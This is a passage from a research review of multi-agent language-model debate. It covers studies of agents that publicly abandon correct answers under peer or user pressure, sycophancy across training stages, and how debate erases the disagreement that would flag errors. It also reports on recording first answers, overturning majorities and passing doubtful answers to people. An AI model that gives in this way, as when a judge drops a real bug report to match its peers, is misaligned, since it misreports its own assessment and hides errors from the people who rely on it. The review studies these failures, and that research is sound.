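Baltaji and colleagues interpret such reversions as conformity under peer pressure. However, the reversion rate was highest, at 0.71, in groups where all five agents had started with the same opinion and there was no disagreement to yield to. Something else must therefore explain some of the gap between public and private answers, such as random variation, the instruction to debate, or the errors the researchers report in the summaries of what agents said. Also, 15.6% of the opinions given after a debate matched neither the agent's first opinion nor anything said in the debate. The experiment shows that an agent's public statements are a poor guide to its private ones, but it doesn't establish that peer pressure is the reason.

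### A premise that nobody states

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for traces of the abandoned answer inside the model. They first tried to read the answer itself, a multiple-choice letter, but the method failed a basic check. In 1,000 cases where a coordinator told agents which letter to report, the readout never ranked the agent's own letter first. So they looked for an intermediate step in reaching the answer.

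Their questions took two steps to answer. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Neither the question nor any agent mentions Spain, which the researchers call the *bridge*. They used only facts for which the model could complete each step and answer the whole question, which were between 3% and 9% of a collection of 45,595. The agent first answered alone. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and a moderator asked the agent to answer again.

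A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every position in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a score for every word or word fragment it could write next. Researchers can apply a similar conversion to the numbers from an earlier layer to see which words score highest at that stage, before the model writes anything. The simplest method, the *logit lens*, applies the final conversion directly. The *Jacobian lens*, Ni and Zou's main tool, first adjusts for how the remaining layers change the numbers on average.

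The researchers took the reading just before the agent began its second answer, and checked whether the bridge was among the 100 highest-scoring fragments out of at least 128,000. The retention score is how often the bridge was in the top 100 minus how often an unrelated entity was. For each model, they fixed the layers and hypotheses before collecting the test data. They also ran a version in which the words "(answer submitted)" replaced the agent's first answer. The retention scores below cover only agents that gave in.

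| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Retention | Gave in, first answer hidden | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

With the first answer visible, agents of three models still represented the original bridge while stating the peers' answer. On the same records, the logit lens gave scores of at most 0.06. Giving in weakened the representation. Compared with the same questions when the peers gave the right answer, retention fell to 89% of its level in the small Qwen model, 52% in the larger one, 28% in Gemma and 6% in Llama. The scores also depend on the cut-off. When only the top ten fragments are counted, the small Qwen model scores 0.12 and the others score zero.

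In the hidden-answer version, all four models still represented the bridge, including Llama, which barely did so when its first answer was visible. They must therefore have computed it from the question, rather than working backwards to Spain from their own earlier "Madrid".

Hiding an agent's first answer also changed how often it gave in, most of all for Qwen3.5-4B, which went from 8% to 89%. This resembles Deutsch and Gerard's finding that people are less likely to change an answer they have written down, but a simpler explanation for models may be that they copy a repeated phrase. The scripted peers repeat one sentence word for word, and the agent's turn begins with the same words, so without its own earlier sentence the agent has only the wrong version to copy. An agent that gave in this way would have been neither persuaded nor trying to fit in. Llama, which ran in a different prompt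 format, gave in less often when its answer was hidden.

Ni and Zou then tried to restore the original answer by adding the pattern associated with the bridge to the model's internal state. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely next word in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for the pattern of an unrelated bridge. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19% and 9%. In Gemma the original bridge did no better than an unrelated one, and in Llama it had no effect. Adding the pattern for the original answer itself worked 66–98% of the time in every model, so the method could change answers. Ni and Zou chose the best-performing strength for the added pattern after seeing the results, so the Qwen figures are somewhat inflated.

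Representing a premise does not show that an agent believes it. The question mentions the Sagrada Familia, so computing "Spain" may be part of reading it, and an agent that had come to accept the wrong final answer could still represent the right country. A low retention score also does not show that the peers persuaded the agent. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a wrong bridge regardless of what they believed, and gave them no reason to change their minds, they almost always complied, and retention fell to 0.25 in the small Qwen model and to 0.04 or less in the others. The results also cover a narrow range of facts, mainly where people were born or where they and their universities were based, because agents almost never gave in on questions about capitals.

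In unscripted debates among three copies of a model, only Llama produced enough cases to measure. The 29 Llama agents that gave in had a retention score of 0.20, even with their first answers visible. Choosing the group's answer from internal readings instead of stated answers didn't help in the first debate round. For Qwen3.5-4B, using internal readings gave the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 76% for stated answers.

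### Agreeableness or a reasonable response to evidence

A common explanation for giving way is that training on human preferences makes models agreeable, first to users and then to peers. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied agreeableness in five-round debates between copies of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Among debates that began with a disagreement and at least one right agent, they measured the share that did not end with every agent right, which they called "disagreement collapse". Two Llamas on CommonsenseQA had a collapse rate of 86% and scored 83.7%, compared with 85.0% for a single Llama. Three Qwens on MMLU-Pro had a collapse rate of 32% and scored 72.1%, compared with 66.5% for a single Qwen. The measure also counts debates that ended with the agents still divided, so a high rate does not by itself mean that right agents gave way.

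Across the CommonsenseQA debates, agents that abandoned correct answers more often also had higher sycophancy scores, with a correlation of 0.90. Another model, GPT-5-mini, assigned the scores by reading the transcripts and looking for agents that changed their responses to match others "without independent reasoning". Some correlation was inevitable, because switching to a peer's answer is part of what GPT-5-mini was looking for. It also saw only the transcripts, which aren't enough to tell whether an agent was persuaded or just complied.

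The researchers' other experiment set agreeableness directly, using eight prompts that ranged from an independent "troublemaker" to a "peacemaker" told to agree even at the cost of accuracy. Two Qwens scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on CommonsenseQA depending on the prompts, and did worst when both were peacemakers. The prompts made the most difference for a Llama and a Qwen on MMLU-Pro, where scores varied by 5.9 points. Extreme agreeableness therefore does some harm, but the experiment does not show that agreeableness is why agents without such prompts change their answers. Some of the best results came from combining peacemakers with troublemakers, though the best of dozens of combinations probably owe part of their scores to chance.

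Agents may instead follow their peers because peers are often right. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of its answer to a two-option question, and three peers, each right 70% of the time, all disagree with it. If the peers reached their answers independently, the agent's answer has only a 24% chance of being right, and the agent should switch. If the peers are copies that share one error, they count as a single opinion, so the chance is 63% and the agent should keep its answer. An agent can therefore switch when it shouldn't because it overestimates its peers' independence, even if it has no tendency to please them.

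Several findings support this account. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, found that models followed a wrong majority more often when they had been less confident in their own answers. Llama-3-8B also conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models and found that one wrong peer overturned 11.2% of correct MMLU answers and four overturned 22.8%. Giving reasons made peers more persuasive, while asserting confidence made them less so, which fits the idea that models weigh evidence better than the idea that they give way to avoid disagreement. Hao and colleagues likewise found that a detailed wrong argument swayed agents more than empty text did. In Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' study, however, the smaller models conformed more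 when peers sounded confident.

Deutsch and Gerard predicted that uncertainty would make people more open both to taking others' answers as evidence and to going along with others' expectations. Greater conformity under uncertainty therefore can't show whether an agent has changed its mind. A model with little reason to prefer its own answer also loses little by agreeing without being persuaded. Wynn and colleagues promised agents a reward for correct answers, but this didn't settle the question either, because an agent that already trusted its peers would have had no reason to behave differently.

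### Models before and after preference training

Differences between finished models are weak evidence about the effects of training. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), public conformity ranged from 64% for GPT-4o-mini to 92% for Llama 3.3 70B, with the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro at 79%. The paper suggests that training methods explain the pattern, but these models differ in many other ways. A better test compares the same model at successive stages of training. Developers first train a *base model* to continue ordinary text, then usually fine-tune it on example replies, and then carry out preference training.

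In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) compared base versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models with the finished versions, which had received further training. Each model saw three other models, whose replies were scripted, argue for the same wrong answer to a humanities question that it had answered correctly and confidently alone. The researchers presented these peers in three ways, and base models gave in at least as often as finished ones in 10 of the 12 comparisons. When the peers had names, Gemma gave in 56.5% of the time before the further training and 15.2% after it, but Mistral's rate rose from 58.2% to 87.2%. These four figures come from slightly different sets of questions. Zhu and colleagues also found less conformity after further training in all four model families they tested.

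These results make it unlikely that models follow their peers only because of preference training, but the experiments have two limitations. The finished models had gone through both fine-tuning and preference training, so one stage could have increased conformity while the other reduced it. Also, in both experiments, as in Weng and colleagues' test, the model saw its peers' answers before giving any of its own in that conversation, whereas agents in a debate answer first.

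The second gap matters because the two situations seem to involve different tendencies. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Base models already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt. But when a user objected to an answer the model had just given, base models mostly kept it, while every later version dropped it more often than its base did. Post-training also made models much firmer in their answers. When given a suggestion, a finished model may therefore change its answer less often than its base, even if it gives the suggestion just as much weight. This could explain part of the drop in conformity that the peer experiments found.

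Even when the objections come from users, the evidence doesn't show that preference training alone makes models give way. In the same tests, Tülu 3 models gave way most after fine-tuning and less after preference training, while OLMo 2 models gave way more with each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests of sycophancy on three model families. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and most of the sycophancy was already there after fine-tuning. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that OLMo 3 abandoned right answers under user pressure 12% of the time before preference training and 32% after it.

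Much of the training data behind that jump paired a preferred reply from a large Qwen model with a rejected reply from a small one, so human raters' taste for agreement was not the direct cause. The large model was far more sycophantic, although the replies contained no obvious examples of giving in to a user. When Blank and colleagues trained on this part of the data alone, the rate was 35%, and when they swapped the preferred and rejected replies, it fell to 0.6%. Preference training can therefore make a model give way more or less, depending on which model wrote the preferred replies.

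Nobody appears to have tested directly whether preference training makes agents give way to their peers in debate. The experiment would need a model family with public versions from every training stage, such as OLMo 3 or Tülu 3. Each version would commit to an answer, then see either its peers' replies or a request to reconsider alone. The experiment would compare answers held with equal confidence and vary how reliable the peers were. If preference training makes agents agreeable to peers, they should give way more often after that stage, even when the peers have a poor record. If agents are weighing evidence, they should follow reliable peers more than unreliable ones. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models deferred more to human experts than to other language models, which suggests that they make some distinctions of this kind, but it compared sources rather than training stages.

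## What is lost when the group becomes unanimous

Anyone who sees a split vote knows that at least one agent is wrong and can check the dissenting answer. Debate can therefore do harm even when it leaves accuracy unchanged, because once the vote is unanimous, a person or program can no longer use disagreement to find the group's mistakes.

### Seven judges and three rounds

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured this loss by having seven language models from seven providers, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judge whether code was correct. Seven other models had written the code, 600 solutions to problems from two programming benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Shu ran the full set of tests on each solution to determine whether it worked. In round 0, the judges gave their verdicts without seeing one another's. In each of the three debate rounds that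 followed, a judge saw its six peers' previous verdicts, unnamed and in random order, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each.

The table covers the 291 solutions for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round.

| Round | Unanimous votes | Verdicts changed since the previous round | Votes split 4–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.5% | – | 10 |
| 1 | 95.2% | 11.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0.7% | 0 |
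| 3 | 99.3% | 0.1% | 0 |

The majority was right on 91.8% of the solutions before debate and 92.4% after every debate round, a difference of two solutions. Unanimity rose by 60 percentage points during the debate, and 93% of that rise came in the first round, so stopping early would have preserved little disagreement.

Before debate, the majority was wrong on 24 solutions, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and no judge dissented on any of them. Unanimous wrong verdicts therefore rose from 8 to 22.

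Shu also checked which way the judges moved, using 323 solutions with readable verdicts in rounds 0 and 1. The judges changed 276 verdicts. In six of these cases, the peers had split three to three. Of the other 270 changes, 260 (96.3%) matched the verdict of most peers. One judge had found a real bug and then dropped its objection because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". But the initial majority was right on 92% of these solutions, so a judge correcting its own mistake without following the majority would usually have moved in the same direction.

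The study's main weakness is that it lost a disproportionate share of the disputed solutions. Shu permanently dropped a solution once any judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which removed 277 of the 600 in the first debate round. Of the dropped solutions, 31.1% had begun with a 4–3 vote, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The first majority had been right on only 70.8% of the dropped solutions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about closely disputed cases, where a correct minority matters most. One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. When Shu left that model out, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, but this check covered only 298 solutions, so most of the disputed ones were still missing. In a smaller test on 141 MATH-500 problems, unanimity similarly rose from 73.8% to 97.2% in one round, and unanimous wrong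 verdicts rose from one to seven.

### How much of the agreement came from peers

To find out what made the judges agree, Shu reran the first debate round under three other conditions. The judges took a second look without peers in the first, saw their peers' real verdicts without the reasoning in the second, and saw random verdicts with stock justifications unrelated to the code in the third. All the conditions started from the same first verdicts, and 280 solutions had readable replies in every condition.

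| Condition | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|
| First verdicts | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts | 78.2% |
| Second look without peers | 83.6% |
| Real verdicts, no reasoning | 89.6% |
| Full debate | 93.9% |

The second look alone produced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity that full debate produced. Seeing peers' real verdicts raised this to 91.5%, and seeing their reasoning added the last 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). Judges changed about the same number of verdicts in every condition. Because unanimity rose so much in the second look, most of the changes there very probably went towards the existing majority, so much of the 96.3% would probably have occurred without any peers. Reasoning may have had a small effect partly because the format limited each judge's reply to 400 tokens and showed its peers only 400 characters.

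When judges saw random verdicts, 89.5% of their changes went towards the majority they were shown. Shu interprets this as judges following noise, but a general tendency to switch from "incorrect" to "correct" on a second look would give a similar figure. Each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", to match the judges' real first verdicts, so six of them produce a "correct" majority about 99% of the time when they don't tie.

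Batra and colleagues, who followed groups of three copies of one model for twelve rounds, found that peers mattered much more. Among groups that began divided, 94–99% were unanimous after debate, compared with about 36% when the agents reconsidered alone. In their main experiment, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after private revision. The number of options may explain part of the difference from Shu's result. A judge with only two possible verdicts joins the majority whenever it abandons a minority view, whereas an agent with four or more options can switch to another minority answer. Shu's judges also had to put their verdict on the first line of the reply, so their first verdicts may have been hasty.

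### Why replacing one vote rarely matters

Suppose a developer has some evidence from outside the panel, such as the result of running the code on a few tests, and uses it to replace one judge's vote. This can change the result only if the vote was as close as possible. The proof takes two lines:

*Let an odd number k of judges choose between two verdicts, with s votes for the winner, so that s ≥ (k + 1)/2 and the margin is 2s − k.*

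*Replacing one vote lowers s by at most one, so the winner can change only if s = (k + 1)/2, which is a margin of one.*

With seven judges, that means a 4–3 vote. The effect of the replacement on accuracy is therefore:

change in accuracy = P(margin of one) × [P(error fixed | margin of one) − P(error introduced | margin of one)]

The quality of the outside evidence affects only the bracketed term. If debate removes all the one-vote margins, the first factor is zero, so even perfect evidence has no effect.

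Shu tested this by replacing each judge in turn with a check that ran a fixed 20% of each problem's tests, which gave 2,037 substitutions per round. Eight substitutions changed the panel's verdict before debate, all for the better, but none did after any debate round. Debate removed a real but tiny benefit, since the eight changes came from only two solutions. In the full set of 600 solutions, 98 had a 4–3 vote. The check raised accuracy on those by 5.8 points, but the confidence interval, −1.1 to 12.6, includes zero.

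A program that can overrule the whole panel avoids this limit, but it needs a rule for when to do so. Shu let the test results overrule any 4–3 vote. This corrected two verdicts before debate, but the rule never applied after debate. When the test results could overrule the panel after debate regardless of the margin, they corrected one verdict and made two correct verdicts wrong.

### Disagreement as a warning of error

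The better a group's disagreement predicts its errors, the more the group loses when that disagreement disappears. In Shu's full set of 600, a close vote was a useful warning. The first majority was right on 65.3% of the 4–3 votes and 85.5% of the others. The 4–3 votes made up a sixth of the total but contained about a third of the errors.

The presence of any dissent at all was a much poorer guide to whether the majority was wrong. Among the 291 solutions that stayed in the experiment, the majority was wrong on about 9% of the split votes (16 of 176) and 7% of the unanimous ones (8 of 115). Shu reports that two-thirds of the errors before debate occurred in split votes, but so did 160 correct verdicts.

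Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tested agreement as a warning sign in a medical question-answering system. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B answered each question. If they disagreed, the system retrieved medical texts and had them answer again, for up to eight rounds or until all eight matched. The researchers scored how well different signals separated right from wrong final answers, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, agreement among the final answers scored 0.512 and agreement among the first answers scored 0.677. The low score for final agreement is almost inevitable, because the system stops once all the copies agree and nearly every question ends in agreement. A combined score using 34 features of the whole process reached 0.696, so the first answers contained most of the useful information.

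The time a group took to agree also indicated how likely it was to be wrong. The error rate rose from 13.4% among groups whose first answers were unanimous to 58.2% among groups that first agreed in round four. Anyone shown only the final vote would see eight matching answers in both cases.

Disagreement isn't always a sign that a group's answer is unreliable, even before any discussion. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), the gap between the most and least generous members of an AI judging panel had a correlation of only 0.02 with whether the panel's ruling flipped. That test was about unstable rulings rather than wrong ones, but it is a reason to measure how informative disagreement is in each system.

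### Overturning the majority

A minority that keeps its correct answer through the debate is still outvoted. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tried to identify these cases and overturn the result. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 questions from six benchmarks for two rounds. The final vote was still two to one on 686 questions (39.1%). Shu's panel ended with far less disagreement. This may be because He and colleagues gave each agent a different role, with GPT-4o-mini instructed to resist conformity, and because Shu had lost most of the disputed cases.

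The lone agent was right on 175 of the 686 split questions. The majority vote scored 74.3% over all questions, and siding with the lone agent in exactly those 175 cases would have raised this to 84.3%. A program that decides when to overturn the vote would improve the score only if it corrected wrong votes more often than it overturned correct ones.

He and colleagues first gave GPT-4o the full debate record and let it decide. It overturned 164 majorities and was right in 70 of them (42.7%), for a net loss of 1.37 points. Picking at random would have been right only 25.5% of the time, so GPT-4o had some ability to spot a correct minority, but it overturned the majority too often.

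Their own method reduces each debate to 22 features:

- Ten describe how the agents argued, such as whether the minority held its position throughout, whether it introduced new arguments, and how often other agents endorsed each side's reasoning.
- Four describe the votes, such as the number of different first answers and how many agents switched.
- Eight are ratings by GPT-4o, which scores each side's reasoning without knowing the right answer and notes, for example, whether the minority found an error in the majority's argument.

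A statistical model built from many small decision trees, trained on debates with known answers, estimates the chance that the minority is right. The program overturns the vote only when this estimate passes a threshold, which the researchers set so that at least 95% of correct majorities would be kept.

| Rule | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
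| GPT-4o reads the record and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Trained model, 22 features | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |
| Trained model without GPT-4o's ratings | 32 | 7 | +1.43 |

The trained model was right in 81.2% of its reversals because it made so few. It recovered 22.3% of the correct minority answers, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. The most useful features counted endorsements, and the model did almost as well without GPT-4o's ratings.

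The gain of 1.71 points is probably somewhat too high. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they then reported, and one benchmark had only 33 split votes. A single threshold for all six benchmarks, also chosen on the same data, gave a gain of 1.08 points. The model also needs debates with known answers before anyone can use it on a new kind of question.

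The count of wrong reversals is probably too high, because He and colleagues treat the majority as right on all 511 other split questions. On GSM8K, this would mean that the majority was right in 79% of split votes but only 61% of unanimous ones, which is hard to believe of grade-school math. More likely, neither side was right on some of the split questions. Some of GPT-4o's "wrong" reversals would then have replaced one wrong answer with another without lowering accuracy, and its net loss would be smaller than 1.37 points.

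WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, avoids this difficulty because each question has only two options. The majority was right in 86% of the split votes and about 84% of the unanimous ones, so disagreement that remained after debate did not indicate a higher chance of error on that test.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, compare the arguments themselves. Their program divides each reply into steps and merges matching steps into a tree, where two replies share a branch until they diverge. A model then compares only the next few steps on each side of the split and picks a side. The researchers trained this model on right and wrong branches with varying amounts of support, so that it couldn't rely on popularity.

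The agents were small Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K questions where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, the method picked the right answer 65.35% of the time, compared with 6.70% for an ordinary model judge. On AMC competition problems the figures were 81.82% and 72.73%, but that could mean as few as nine and eight correct answers out of eleven. Accuracy after debate rose from 83.5% to 87.4% on GSM8K, so right reversals outnumbered wrong ones. The gain on MMLU was smaller, at 2.1 points, perhaps because a false factual claim is harder to detect from a few lines of reasoning than a faulty calculation.

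### Deciding when not to answer

A program that can't tell which side of a dispute is right can still pass doubtful answers to a person. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) developed a rule for this called *conformal social choice*. Three agents (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B) debate, each stating a probability for every option in each round. The program averages these into P(*y*), the group's probability for option *y*.

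It then calibrates itself on *n* questions with known answers. Each of these gets a score of 1 minus the group's probability for the right answer, so a high score means the group was badly wrong. For a chosen error rate α, the threshold *q* is the score in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. On a new question, the program keeps every option that passes this threshold:

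*C* = {*y* : P(*y*) ≥ 1 − *q*}

If one option remains, the system gives it as the answer. If several remain, a person receives the shortlist, and if none remains, a person reviews the whole question. When the round is fixed in advance, the remaining options will include the right answer on at least 1 − α of new questions on average, provided that those questions come from the same population as the calibration questions. Even with α = 0.05, this doesn't mean that an answer left alone on the list is right 95% of the time.

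The threshold varies by subject. For law questions at α = 5%, *q* was 0.997 in the last round, so an option stayed on the list if the agents gave it an average probability of at least 0.3%. About seven of the ten options stayed on average, and only 6.2% of law questions were ever reduced to one. In mathematics, an option needed at least 26%, and 98.2% of questions were reduced to one.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the rule on 4,158 questions from eight subjects in MMLU-Pro. The agents disagreed at first on 1,963 of them, and 469 of these (23.9%) ended in a unanimous wrong answer. The rate ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law. Including the questions they had agreed on from the start, the agents were unanimously wrong on 586 questions and unanimously right on 3,434 after the last round.

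At α = 5%, the rule kept more than one option for 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers and 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. If the system withheld all of these answers for human review, the error rate among the remaining unanimous answers would fall from 14.6% to about 4.3%, but people would have to review roughly 1,575 answers to catch 480 errors. The rule worked worst where the agents were most confident, and in mathematics it caught only 11.4% of the unanimous wrong answers.

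A much simpler rule, answering only when the group's top option had a probability of at least 95%, did about as well. It would have withheld 79.4% of the unanimous wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones. The calibrated rule's advantages over it are its guarantee and its shortlist. But the guarantee doesn't cover a system that stops the debate in the first round that leaves only one option. With a different set of agents, the right answer stayed on the list for only 90.5–92.6% of physics questions, short of the 95% target.

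Debate had mixed effects on these agents. In engineering, the majority's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 80.0%, a far larger gain than Shu found, but DeepSeek-R1 also improved when revising alone, from 58.4% to 78.3%. In health, accuracy rose by about one percentage point, but the average shortlist grew from 3.7 options to 4.1. As the agents became more confident in wrong answers, the right answer's share shrank, so the program had to keep options with less and less support to avoid dropping the right one.

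### Recording first answers or repairing the verdict

On MMLU-Pro, 469 of the 586 unanimous wrong answers began with disagreement, so a program that checked only whether the agents' first answers matched would have flagged 80% of them, nearly as many as the calibrated rule applied after debate. It would also have flagged about 40% of the unanimous right answers, compared with the rule's 31.9%. This check is cruder, but it needs no calibration or extra model calls, because the agents produce their first answers anyway.

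A record also preserves answers that no agent holds at the end. In *The Cost of Consensus*, ten Ministral agents revising privately solved 100 GSM-Hard problems that they failed to solve by debating. In the first round of the debate, at least one agent had the right answer on 96 of these problems, and a majority had it on 56. A program given only the final votes might have no right answer to choose. If the first answers had been saved, a majority vote on them would have solved the 56, and a checker could have looked for the right answer on the other 40.

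Preventing harmful flips during the debate would make both measures less necessary. But Hao and colleagues' instruction to hold firm didn't raise accuracy when they applied it without knowing which models were right. An oracle that locks correct answers in place also needs to know which answers are correct.

Shu recommends running any outside check before the agents reconsider at all, since even reconsidering privately removed most of the disagreement. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), a tool for evaluating AI agents, similarly measures disagreement before discussion. Its judges score each item independently, and the program measures the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The judges discuss only items with a large gap, and any disagreement that remains stays in the record. Saving the agents' reasoning as well as their answers would be sensible, since *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026)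 found that agents can lose facts and viewpoints as they converge.

Recorded disagreement can't reveal an error that every agent makes from the start. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how common these shared errors are among nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, without any discussion. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then *k* judges carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

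effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With a correlation (φ) of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been wrong together. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because the benchmark includes ambiguous sentences and takes the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Medical exam questions are less open to opinion, and Wang, Wang and Yang found that 100 of 746 unanimous first votes on them were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder medical test, 79.0% of unanimous first votes were wrong.

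To expose such errors, Wang, Wang and Yang had the model write search queries that might undermine the agreed answer, retrieved medical texts with them, and asked all eight copies again. Across three medical tests, the majority abandoned 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of the right ones, so it kept most of the wrong answers. The reversals depended on relevant texts. On MedQA, an instruction to play devil's advocate without any texts overturned none of the 746 votes, and irrelevant texts overturned only 1% of the wrong ones. When the relevant texts came with a neutral instruction, the panel gave up 12.0% of its wrong answers and 3.6% of its right ones, which is about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones. A reversal is therefore a reason to have a person check the answer rather than let the system switch to the new one.

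## Debate compared with a vote on the first answers

If a system saves its agents' first answers, comparing a vote on those answers with the debate's final answer shows what the discussion added. Many early studies instead compared debate with a single agent, which favours debate because debate also pools several answers. If five agents are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, at least three of them will be right 84% of the time, even without any discussion.

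### Choosing a fair baseline

A vote on the first answers takes much less computation than the debate that follows. If debate does no better than this vote, the extra computation was wasted. If debate does better, the gain may still come from the extra computation rather than the discussion, since the same computation could have produced more first answers to vote on. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) states in *PACE* that a baseline using less computation than debate can show that debate adds nothing, but showing that debate adds something requires a baseline that uses at least as much.

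The simplest way to compare debate with voting at equal cost is to count replies. Three agents that answer and then debate for two rounds write nine replies, so the matching baseline is a vote among nine independent answers from the same model, a method called *self-consistency*. Counting replies still favours debate because it leaves out the cost of reading peers' messages. In *The Cost of Consensus*, debate among Ministral agents used more than twice as many tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes) as private revision. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) adds that peers' messages can use up a token budget that agents could have spent on their own reasoning.

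Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent answers that use as many tokens as a debate. Let *K* agents reply in *T* rounds, counting round 0, and let *r* be the reply's share of the tokens in one question and answer. If agents read only the latest replies, then:

equivalent answers = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

The first term counts the replies agents write, and the second counts the replies they read. With five agents, two debate rounds after the first answers, and a question as long as its answer (*r* = ½), the total is 15 + 20 = 35. A vote that used the same number of tokens would therefore have 35 voters rather than five.

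### Five agents on seven tests

Choi and colleagues compared debate among five agents with a vote on the same agents' first answers, which takes less computation. The agents were all copies of one model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. The tests were arithmetic, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, the medicine and formal logic questions from MMLU, HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a passage), and HH-RLHF (picking the chatbot reply that people preferred). The debates used three layouts: each agent read all the others' replies, each read only some of them, or a central agent combined the replies.

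For Qwen, a single agent averaged 72.05% across the seven tests, the best of the nine debate settings averaged 73.77%, and the vote averaged 76.91%. For Llama, the three figures were 62.03%, 69.90% and 72.42%. The best debates therefore lost about two-thirds of voting's gain over a single agent for Qwen, and about a quarter for Llama. The table shows Qwen's results when every agent read all the others, the layout with the best average.

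| Test | One agent | Vote on first answers | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
| Medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 47.6 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 50.7 |

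The vote's lead comes entirely from the first two rows. On the other five tests, two-round debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. None of these differences is large, and the one in formal logic amounts to two questions out of 126. With Llama, the vote also had the higher average on those five tests, at 66.1% compared with 64.7% for debate.

Debate lowered accuracy most on arithmetic. Individual Qwen agents' accuracy fell from 81.4% on their own to 54.0% after one round of debate. When a central agent combined the replies, the group's accuracy after two rounds was 43.0%. Voting works especially well on arithmetic because wrong answers rarely match, so two correct answers out of five can win if the other three all differ.

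It isn't clear why so many correct arithmetic answers were lost. The agents may have copied one another's errors, but the set-up may also have contributed. Choi and colleagues limited each reply to 512 tokens and asked for the final answer at the end, so an agent that first worked through its peers' solutions could have run out of tokens before giving its answer. Its reply would then count as wrong even though no peer had persuaded it to change its answer.

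In one check on GSM8K, debate beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0% when answers were read with the program from Du and colleagues' original study. With a stricter answer format that made replies easier to read correctly, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the early gains from debate may therefore have come from agents presenting their answers more clearly, not from better answers.

The two methods scored about the same with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On GSM8K, the vote scored 94.3% and the best debate 94.0%, and both scored 86.7% on HellaSwag. A single copy scored only 75.7% on GSM8K, below the much smaller Qwen model, which again suggests a problem with formatting or length. With three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate scored within about a point of the vote on each of four tests. Similarly, Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's vote was no better after a full exchange than after a second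 look.

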